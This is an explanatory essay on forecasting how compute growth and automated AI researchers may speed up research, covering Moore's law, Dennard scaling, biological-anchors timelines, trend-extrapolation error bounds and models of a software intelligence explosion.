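# Forecasting how far more computing power and automated researchers will speed up research

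## How computing grew, and what a forecast of faster research has to predict

The amount of computing that a given sum buys has grown roughly exponentially since the early 1960s, and researchers in almost every science now depend on it. Forecasters have long used that growth to predict how fast research will advance. In the last few years they have had to add a second input, the automated researcher, which is an AI system that does research tasks a human researcher would otherwise do. Their forecasts differ widely, and much of the disagreement is about what limits research. Those limits can change, as they have a few times in the history of computing.

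### Moore's law

The growth of computing is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) began by asking how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, so at first the cost per component falls almost in proportion. But larger circuits fail more often in manufacture, and past some point the share of working chips drops fast enough to push the cost per component back up.

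The cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number of components per chip. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975. He was predicting that the number would double every year for a decade, based on a line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

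The prediction held anyway. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, put the growth since 1959 at about 65,000-fold and split it into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, mostly in using less of the surface for wiring and isolation. This was the largest of the three contributions, but Moore saw room for only perhaps another factor of four from it. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s. This slower rate is what people now call Moore's law.

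Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law makes two claims, that the number of transistors doubles every two years and that this happens "with minimal rise in cost". The first can hold even if the second fails. Cost per transistor is the price of a processed wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new manufacturing process fits twice as many working transistors on a wafer, each transistor costs half as much when the wafer's price stays the same, but just as much as before when the wafer's price doubles. In both cases density scaling, the fitting of more transistors into each square millimetre, has gone to plan. The dispute over the recent flattening of cost per transistor is about the second claim.

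The first claim has also become less accurate. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) dates the slowdown in density to around 2000 and finds that by 2018 chips were behind Moore's projection by a factor of about 15.

### Why chips also got faster, until about 2005

Cheap transistors alone would not have made computers fast, because transistors give off heat. If each new generation of chips packed in more transistors at the same power apiece, the chips would eventually melt. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore treats the control of heat as a precondition for everything else. Moore had noticed in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit of area. IBM engineers Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) gave the full method for doing this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's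 with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

Pick a shrinking factor κ. Divide every dimension of the transistor by κ, including the thickness of its insulating layer. Divide the voltage by κ as well, and multiply by κ the concentration of impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. The current I through the transistor then falls by κ, and so does its capacitance C, the charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. The rest is arithmetic:

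- The time to switch is proportional to VC/I, where V is the voltage, so it falls by κ and the circuit runs κ times faster.
- The power each circuit uses is VI, which falls by κ².
- The area of each circuit also falls by κ², so the power per square millimetre stays where it was.

Dennard and colleagues checked the relations by building transistors with κ = 5. The measured curves of the small devices closely matched those of the large ones once the voltage and current scales were divided by five.

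Manufacturers typically moved in steps of κ = 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Each step gave twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times faster, at the same power and about the same cost. These gains compounded, and better designs added to them. Hennessy's *The End of Moore's Law* (2019) estimates that microprocessors improved 1.4-fold a year for more than 40 years, about a million-fold in all, with clock rates (the number of steps a processor takes per second) rising from 3 million to 4 billion.

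In the 1974 paper, Dennard and colleagues had already found that leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is switched off, did not scale with the rest of the transistor's behaviour. Leakage depends on the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. By the National Research Council's figures, every drop of 100 millivolts in the threshold multiplies leakage by about ten. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter, but lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts increases it about 100,000-fold. By the early 2000s, in the generation of chips that the industry labels 90 nanometres, leakage had become a noticeable part of power consumption, and designers nearly stopped lowering the voltage.

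A simple comparison shows how much they lost. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so with a fixed voltage it falls far less per generation. For one step of κ = 1.4:

| | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 2× | 2× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× |
| Heat per mm² at full speed | 1× | 2× |

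Air can cool a processor only up to about 130 watts, so heat could not double with each generation. Dennard scaling has no exact end date. Hennessy and Patterson see it slowing markedly in 2007 and almost gone by 2012, while the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's was already calling 2004 the year of multicore. "Around 2005" is a reasonable middle estimate.

Designers first responded with multicore chips, which have several slower processors, called cores, instead of one ever-faster processor. This made sense because doubling the transistors in a single processor had been raising its performance by only about 50 percent, whereas two cores can do twice the work if the work can be divided. Often some of it can't be, and Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest is spread over N cores, the job runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times faster. With 64 cores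 and only one percent of the job in sequence, the formula gives about 39 (Hennessy and Patterson say about 35). They also report that yearly gains in the speed of ordinary programs fell from 52 percent in the best years to 23, then 12, then 3.

The second response was to design chips for particular kinds of programs. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015, does little besides multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in running a neural network. On six typical jobs using trained neural networks, it was 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor and more than 80 times as energy-efficient. Graphics chips also gain from doing many identical operations at once. As a result, programs that split into thousands of identical multiplications kept speeding up after 2005, while programs that run step by step mostly did not.

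AI belongs to the first kind, and its use of compute has grown much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute (the total operations used to train a model) has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. Price-performance, the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, has risen by only 49 percent a year since 2023. Most of the growth therefore comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, rather than from better chips, and this has raised the cost of training about 3.5-fold a year.

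### What "faster research" means

Growth in compute is easy to quantify. For research, forecasts usually use a measure called research acceleration, which is how many times faster a field advances than it did during a stated earlier period. For example, if engineers at an AI company used to need a year to halve the compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, and now need six months, the acceleration is 2x.

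The size of a predicted speedup depends on the earlier pace it is compared with. If the field had already doubled its pace between 2023 and 2025, then 2x the 2025 pace is 4x the 2023 pace, and two forecasters can give different numbers for the same future. It also matters how long the speedup lasts. A field that runs at 10x for four months and then returns to its old pace makes three more years of progress than it otherwise would have, which is a lot, but far less than it would make if the 10x pace continued.

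Forecasters also need a way to measure progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a reasonable measure for AI software, the compute efficiency gain. If a new technique reaches the same ability with a third of the training compute, that is a threefold gain. Chip research can be measured by transistor counts and costs. Mathematics and biology have no measures this clear, so estimates of acceleration in those fields are rougher.

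All of these are outputs of research. The inputs are human researchers, automated researchers, and experiment compute, which is the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to train or run finished models. Laboratory sciences also need instruments and materials. Many confident claims about research speed actually describe only one input, and ten times as much of one input can easily give much less than ten times the pace.

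The simplest reason is that the other inputs stay the same. Suppose a project needs six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of waiting for experiments to finish. Automated researchers who did the thinking and programming ten times faster would cut the project from 10 weeks to 4.6, an acceleration of about 2.2x. Even if they did it instantly, the four weeks of experiments would remain, limiting the acceleration to 2.5x. This is Amdahl's law again, with experiments in place of the sequential part of the program.

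Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* reports interviews with AI researchers about an extreme case. In it, 30 digital copies who think 30 times faster replace each employee of an AI company, which gives the company 900 times the cognitive labour. The interviews suggested that compute for experiments would probably still become a bottleneck. In the toy project above, 900 times the labour helps barely more than ten times the labour. But the toy project assumes that the four weeks are fixed, and the interviews also suggested ways to shorten them, by designing experiments better, running smaller ones, and choosing better which ones to run. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how much these workarounds would help.

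Progress can also get harder as it continues. Moore's 1975 paper describes a case in which cleverness had contributed a factor of 100 but could contribute only another factor of four. The industry kept the doubling going afterwards, but its research effort had to grow many times over. When each step takes more research than the last, extra researchers may only keep the pace steady. Ten researchers working in parallel for a year also rarely accomplish as much as one researcher working for ten years, because they will sometimes duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

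A forecast also has to predict what people will do with the time they save. When the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, the median answers were that they worked 3 times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the saved time probably goes to tasks that were not worth doing before. Both figures are self-reports, and METR suspects they are too high.

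The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports a wider gap of the same sort at the AI company Anthropic, based on a METR investigation. In autumn 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, while its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The first figure applies to the newest model and the second to a whole year, so one should not be divided by the other. Still, a forecaster who had assumed that research sped up 12 times would have been badly wrong.

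However, automated researchers, unlike human ones, can improve and multiply when their research succeeds, because better AI software can make each one more capable and let more of them run on the same chips. It is an open question whether this feedback is strong enough to overcome rising difficulty and scarce experiments. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a debate between observers who see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities, and others who see a "mundane extension" of existing software tools.

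Most forecasts of faster research take one of three views. The first is that growing compute will keep driving research progress, as it has so far. Epoch AI calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale". The second is that automated researchers will make AI progress faster and faster even if the stock of chips stops growing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers this plausible. The third is that bottlenecks such as slow or costly experiments will prevent most of the speedup that automated researchers could otherwise bring.

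## The view that growing compute will keep speeding up research

Computers have been getting cheaper for about a century, and many programs get better with more computing power. If both trends continue, a forecaster can predict when computers will gain an ability by estimating how much computing power it needs and finding the year when somebody can afford that much. Such forecasts have been more accurate than many of their critics expected, although some have missed by decades.

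### Dating human-level machines from the price of computing

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve about as fast as their makers get faster computers. To predict when machines could match the brain, Moravec had to estimate how much computing power that would take. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* starts from the retina, because robot vision programs already did part of its job. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to compute one such signal, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per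 second. The best supercomputers of 1998 reached a few percent of that speed. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

Moravec's forecast was roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. An operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, and the brain estimate is loose, so some of the agreement is luck.

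However, a program must first be trained, which takes far more compute than running it afterwards. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. A machine of the size Moravec had in mind would have needed about 30 years to train it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated more boldly. He traced the price of computing back to 1900 through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one reached its limits, engineers had moved on to another, so Kurzweil did not expect the end of Moore's law to end the trend. He also thought the trend was getting steeper. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he says price-performance took three years to double at the start of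 the twentieth century, two years in the middle and less than one by the time he was speaking. He thought this happened because cheaper computing attracts more resources, which make it cheaper still. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and set it out in a 2001 essay of the same name.

Kurzweil extended the curve and expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049, according to *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, 2004). He has also repeatedly forecast an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

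Kurzweil's 2023 forecast failed even by his own estimate of the brain's computing power. He put it at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, 100 times Moravec's figure, and $1,000 bought about half a percent of that at the graphics card's price. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which the card does several times faster, but this closes only part of the gap. Doubling times did not keep shrinking either. Price-performance has recently grown 49 percent a year, doubling every 21 months, which is close to the pace he gave for the middle of the last century. His date of 2029 for human-level AI looks more plausible now. It seemed eccentric for years, but it is at the early end of the range that Astral Codex Ten gives for current opinion, from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

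### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report usually called "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model. Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* uses her forecast to estimate when AI could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called it a draft and its estimates "very much in flux".

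The first step was to estimate how much compute the training would take with the software of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. There are several defensible answers, and she gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them:

| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
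|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network | Training a network that computes as much per second as a brain, with short, medium or long horizons | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ or 10³⁷ | 65% |
| Genome | The same, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

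Cotra assigned the last 10 percent to the possibility that all of these estimates are too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

The horizons in the table describe how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but may take months for one that plans a research programme. Training compute is the computation per second of experience, times the seconds of experience needed for each piece of feedback, times the number of pieces, so a longer horizon multiplies the compute needed. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) and regarded horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

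The next step was to project what developers could afford. Cotra assumed that:

- the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to one percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy;
- better software halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

Multiplying the three (with 2.5 years for software) gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year in effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better software, or a factor of ten every two and a half years. Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022. The medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ is ten factors of ten higher, and effective compute growing at this rate would reach it in about 26 years, or roughly 2048. Cotra's full calculation averages over all the anchors and includes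 a faster build-up before 2025. It gave probabilities of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

Cotra's projections for spending and hardware prices were close, according to Astral Codex Ten. She did not account for developers running each training job for longer, which they did. Her largest error was in software, which she assumed would make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, while the measured figure was about 3.0. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Alexander puts her forecast at 3.6-fold, somewhat above the long-run rate calculated here. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the rough calculation from PaLM gives 2032 instead of 2048.

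Cotra had based her software estimate mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She guessed that progress towards a general system would be slower than on one narrow benchmark, so she lengthened the halving time. Without that adjustment, her estimate of software progress would still have been only 1.7-fold a year. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. In his view, matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while software advances faster on hard tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

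Faster growth trends explain only about half of the shift in the forecast date for full economic automation from 2040 to about 2030. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) put the measured growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model that also includes automated researchers, which moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Moving it to about 2030 also required assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate around 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to support with data. Cotra herself had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

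Some critics rejected the method altogether. The blogger Nostalgebraist said it amounted to little more than assuming that Moore's law would continue. That criticism now looks mostly wrong, since spending and software have contributed more growth than cheaper chips have. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the software forecast rested on very little evidence, and this point turned out to matter much more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected new kinds of AI to make the anchors irrelevant. Alexander sees no such change so far, although Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late.

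Nobody has confirmed the anchors, but the high and low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. Forecasters still use the same structure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also sets a required level of effective compute, but derives it from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

### What more compute bought in five fields

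All of these forecasts assume that more compute reliably produces better results. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) checked this in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* by collecting decades of records on how much compute people used and how well their systems performed.

| Field | Yearly growth in compute | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
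| Chess programs | 38% | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go programs | 95% | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Weather (US temperature, three days ahead) | 51% | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points of similarity to the real structure, out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP's offshore wells) | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

For weather forecasts six or seven days ahead, the share drops to about 75 percent. Across the five fields, compute accounts for 49 to 94 percent of the improvement.

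A correlation like this is weak evidence by itself, because any two things that rise steadily for decades will correlate. Thompson and colleagues rely instead on tests by the engineers in each field. For example, a weather service can run a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves before asking for money for a computer twice as fast.

These tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the improvement it caused. Compute and software improved together, and the percentages attributed to compute include gains from new software written to use faster machines. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the improvement in chess to compute. But they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years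 later. Hardware alone therefore probably accounts for well below 88 percent of the improvement.

The protein and oil results are weaker still. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate compute. In oil, only BP's data were usable, and the 43 points are adjusted for a decline of 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. At BP's growth rate, extra compute would have added only about 10 points a year. If both estimates were right, BP's success rate would have dropped by 4 points every year, which is hard to believe over any long period. The regression has probably not separated the effect of compute from the effect of easy sites running out very well.

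In all of these fields, each further gain of the same size took about ten times as much compute. In chess, for example, if each side has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10⁴ positions, and looking six ahead means checking 10⁶. Each extra move adds roughly the same playing strength but takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height takes eight times the computation.

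Performance is roughly a + b·log₁₀(C), where C is compute and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If C grows by a constant factor every year, its logarithm, and therefore performance, rises by a constant amount. For chess programs, b was 242 rating points and compute grew by 0.14 factors of ten a year. The formula gives a gain of 0.14 × 242, or about 34 points a year, compared with an actual gain of about 38.

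This formula is a problem for the view that more compute will accelerate research, because it implies that compute must grow exponentially just to keep progress steady. Doubling the pace would require squaring the yearly growth factor, so compute for chess would have had to grow by 90 percent a year instead of 38. If chips stop getting cheaper, each further step will cost ten times as much as the last.

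A defender of the view can answer that whether progress looks "steady" depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80 percent against them, or odds of four to one, and another 242 points raises the odds to sixteen to one. Chess programs therefore improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The right scale for research is unclear, because nobody knows whether a scientific tool's value rises in proportion to the fall in its error rate or much faster.

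Thompson and colleagues expect the pattern to hold widely because so much of science and engineering depends on finer approximations, deeper searches and repeated runs. But in their five cases, the computer does nearly all of the work being measured. They did not measure how much faster scientists make discoveries with better forecasts or protein structures.

### How far to trust a trend

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought Cotra's model was overconfident, partly because it treated growth rates as fixed numbers. Her model put the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast below 10 percent. Forecasters who extend a trend should therefore say how far off their forecast could be, and a tested method exists for doing this with technology costs.

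Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work with the natural logarithm of cost, y. They assume that each year's value is last year's value plus an average change μ plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

This is a random walk with drift, so after a bad year costs carry on from wherever they ended up. The usual alternative, a straight line drawn through the data, implies that they will return to the line. Because shocks accumulate in a random walk, a forecast gets less reliable the further ahead it goes.

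Suppose the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and wants to look τ years ahead. The forecast is the latest value plus τ times the average past change. It can go wrong in two ways. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, the τ shocks still to come have a combined variance of K²τ. The average change is also only an estimate, with variance K²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. Adding the two:

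variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 years of transistor prices, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead:

- The expected change in y is 10 × (−0.50) = −5, so the price should fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.
- With m = 37, the variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) ≈ 0.73, and the standard deviation is 0.86.
- The 95 percent range is about 1.7 on either side of −5, so the price should fall by a factor of between 28 and 790.

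To test whether such ranges are reliable, Farmer and Lafond used historical data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. From each past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the six most recent years of data, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as expected from the formula, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this widens the range for transistors to between 16 and 1,400.

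This supports extending trends, since a simple rule worked tolerably well across very different industries. But the test was a little generous, because it covered only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. It left out 13 others, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, and a forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to exclude. Basing forecasts on cumulative production instead does not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

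Forecasting AI is harder because the records are short. For a ten-year forecast, having three yearly changes instead of 37 raises the term in brackets from 12.7 to 43, which makes the range almost twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. Fast-improving technologies also tend to have larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K, which measures the size of the shocks, rises by about 0.76 for each additional 1.0 of yearly improvement in the logarithm of cost.

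Even a long record is little help in predicting when the underlying process will change. Under the corrected formula, ten years without any fall in transistor prices would be more than four standard deviations from the forecast, which is practically impossible. If cost per transistor really has flattened, nobody could have expected it from the previous 38 years of prices. A trend can also speed up unexpectedly, and automated researchers, which played no part in any of the 53 histories, are the most obvious possible cause.

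## The view that automated researchers will accelerate progress even on fixed hardware

An AI company that can't get more chips can still improve its software. If AI systems do the research, each improvement also increases the number of automated researchers working on the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this loop in the 1960s. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

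Forecasters now mostly discuss a narrower possibility, the software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the simplest models, this happens if the research staff grows faster than the remaining research gets harder.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company's chips run 10,000 automated researchers, who find a way to run the same model with half the compute. The same chips can now run 20,000 researchers, who start looking for the next halving. It takes more work because the easy savings are gone. Progress speeds up if the next halving takes less than twice as much work as the last one, but slows down if it takes more, even with twice as many researchers.

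Economists have a standard equation for this kind of race. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain why economic growth had not sped up although the number of researchers had risen for decades:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the software, meaning how much AI work a fixed amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises.
- R is research effort, the number of researchers of a given quality.
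- δ is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- λ describes how much it helps to have more researchers at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. With λ below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, a staff of constant size could raise A by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster the staff has to grow to keep that up.

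Dividing both sides by A gives the pace of progress as a growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). While humans do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

So the pace rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually state the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or how many times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (With λ = 1, the equation makes A proportional to cumulative effort to the power 1/β, so one doubling of effort gives 1/β doublings of A.)

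Take λ = 1 and r = 1.5, which makes β two thirds. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, and ten doublings make it ten times as fast. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling multiplies the pace by only 0.84. If the first doubling takes four months in both cases, they part like this:

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months |
| Fourth | 2 months | 6.7 months |
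| Seventh | 1 month | 11.3 months |
| Tenth | 2 weeks | 19 months |
| All ten | 17.5 months | 8.2 years |
| Pace after ten, compared with the start | 10× | 0.18× |

Human population growth once accelerated in a way similar to the first column, but over a much longer time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses it as an example. More people farmed more land and also thought of better ways to farm, which fed more people. From about 200 million people in the year 0, successive doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration ended because people began to have fewer children. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect r for AI to fall below 1 at some point too, as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

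Over the first year and a half, the size of the jump in research effort when automated researchers first take over can matter more than r, although the threshold gets most of the attention. Suppose the jump makes progress ten times as fast, and r is only 0.8. The first doubling takes 12 days. Progress then slows, and after 13 doublings it is back at about the human pace, but those doublings have taken only 18 months. The r = 1.5 example achieves fewer doublings in the same time without a jump. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden explicitly model the jump and the distance to the limits of software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

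The most dramatic predictions also require a jump. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. It equates that decade with at least a 100,000-fold gain, or about 17 doublings, which takes 19 months in the r = 1.5 example.

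### The argument that AI research would pass the threshold

To estimate r, forecasters compare how much software has improved with how much research effort has grown. If effort doubled four times over some period and software doubled five times, r is 1.25. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if software has improved faster than research effort has grown, its progress would keep accelerating once the software itself multiplied research effort.

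Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from such data that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They don't claim that it certainly would, and they estimate that r is now between 0.5 and 2. The equation ignores that training a new model from scratch takes months and that many experiments need a lot of compute, but they find possible workarounds for both obstacles.

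A company can get around long training times fairly simply, by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If it makes training four times as efficient, it can use a factor of two to train a better model and the other factor of two to finish in half the time. If it does this repeatedly, training runs keep getting shorter. Each model improves less as a result, which slows the loop but need not stop it.

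Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make the same case with newer evidence. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate how many automated researchers one developer could run:

- OpenAI has enough compute for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day.
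- On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low figure would be an enormous increase. But the estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher needs no more compute to run than today's models, which may be optimistic given how much longer models now work on hard problems. It also assumes that all the compute now serving OpenAI's customers would run automated researchers instead. The effect of so many researchers depends heavily on λ. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million is a 10,000-fold increase, which makes progress 10,000 times as fast if λ is 1 but only 100 times as fast if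 λ is 0.5.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. They average published estimates from three subfields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

The λ of 1.40 is odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to 23, because r determines only whether progress accelerates, and how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β.

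A more basic problem is what A should measure. If researchers find a way to run a model with less computing power, the company can run proportionally more copies, as the equation assumes. If they find a way to train a model with less computing power, the company gets a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional number and call this "potentially questionable". The existing estimates of r come from training efficiency, so they don't directly measure the gain in research labor that drives the loop. They could be too high or too low, because one brilliant researcher can sometimes do what a thousand mediocre ones can't.

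Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence but that AI's contribution to research is not yet large enough to start one. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. The agreement among these papers is weaker support than it would be if they were independent, because Tom Davidson co-wrote nearly all of them and Daniel Eth also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

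### Forecasting models that include the loop

Davidson had already built the loop into a forecast in 2023. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says his Full Takeoff Model used the brain comparisons in Cotra's biological anchors to estimate the compute needed for AGI, an AI that can do almost everything people can. The model then split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20 percent of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, software improves faster, so AI can do the next tasks sooner.

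With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and software have grown faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

The same post introduced the AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others released in December 2025. It has three stages. In the first, AI automates programming until it could replace the company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's 80 percent time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research, and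 progress either continues to superintelligence or stalls until more compute is available.

Research taste has its own stage because faster programming hardly helps once a company has more experiments than its chips can run, while better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. The third stage therefore depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which is a version of the r > 1 condition.

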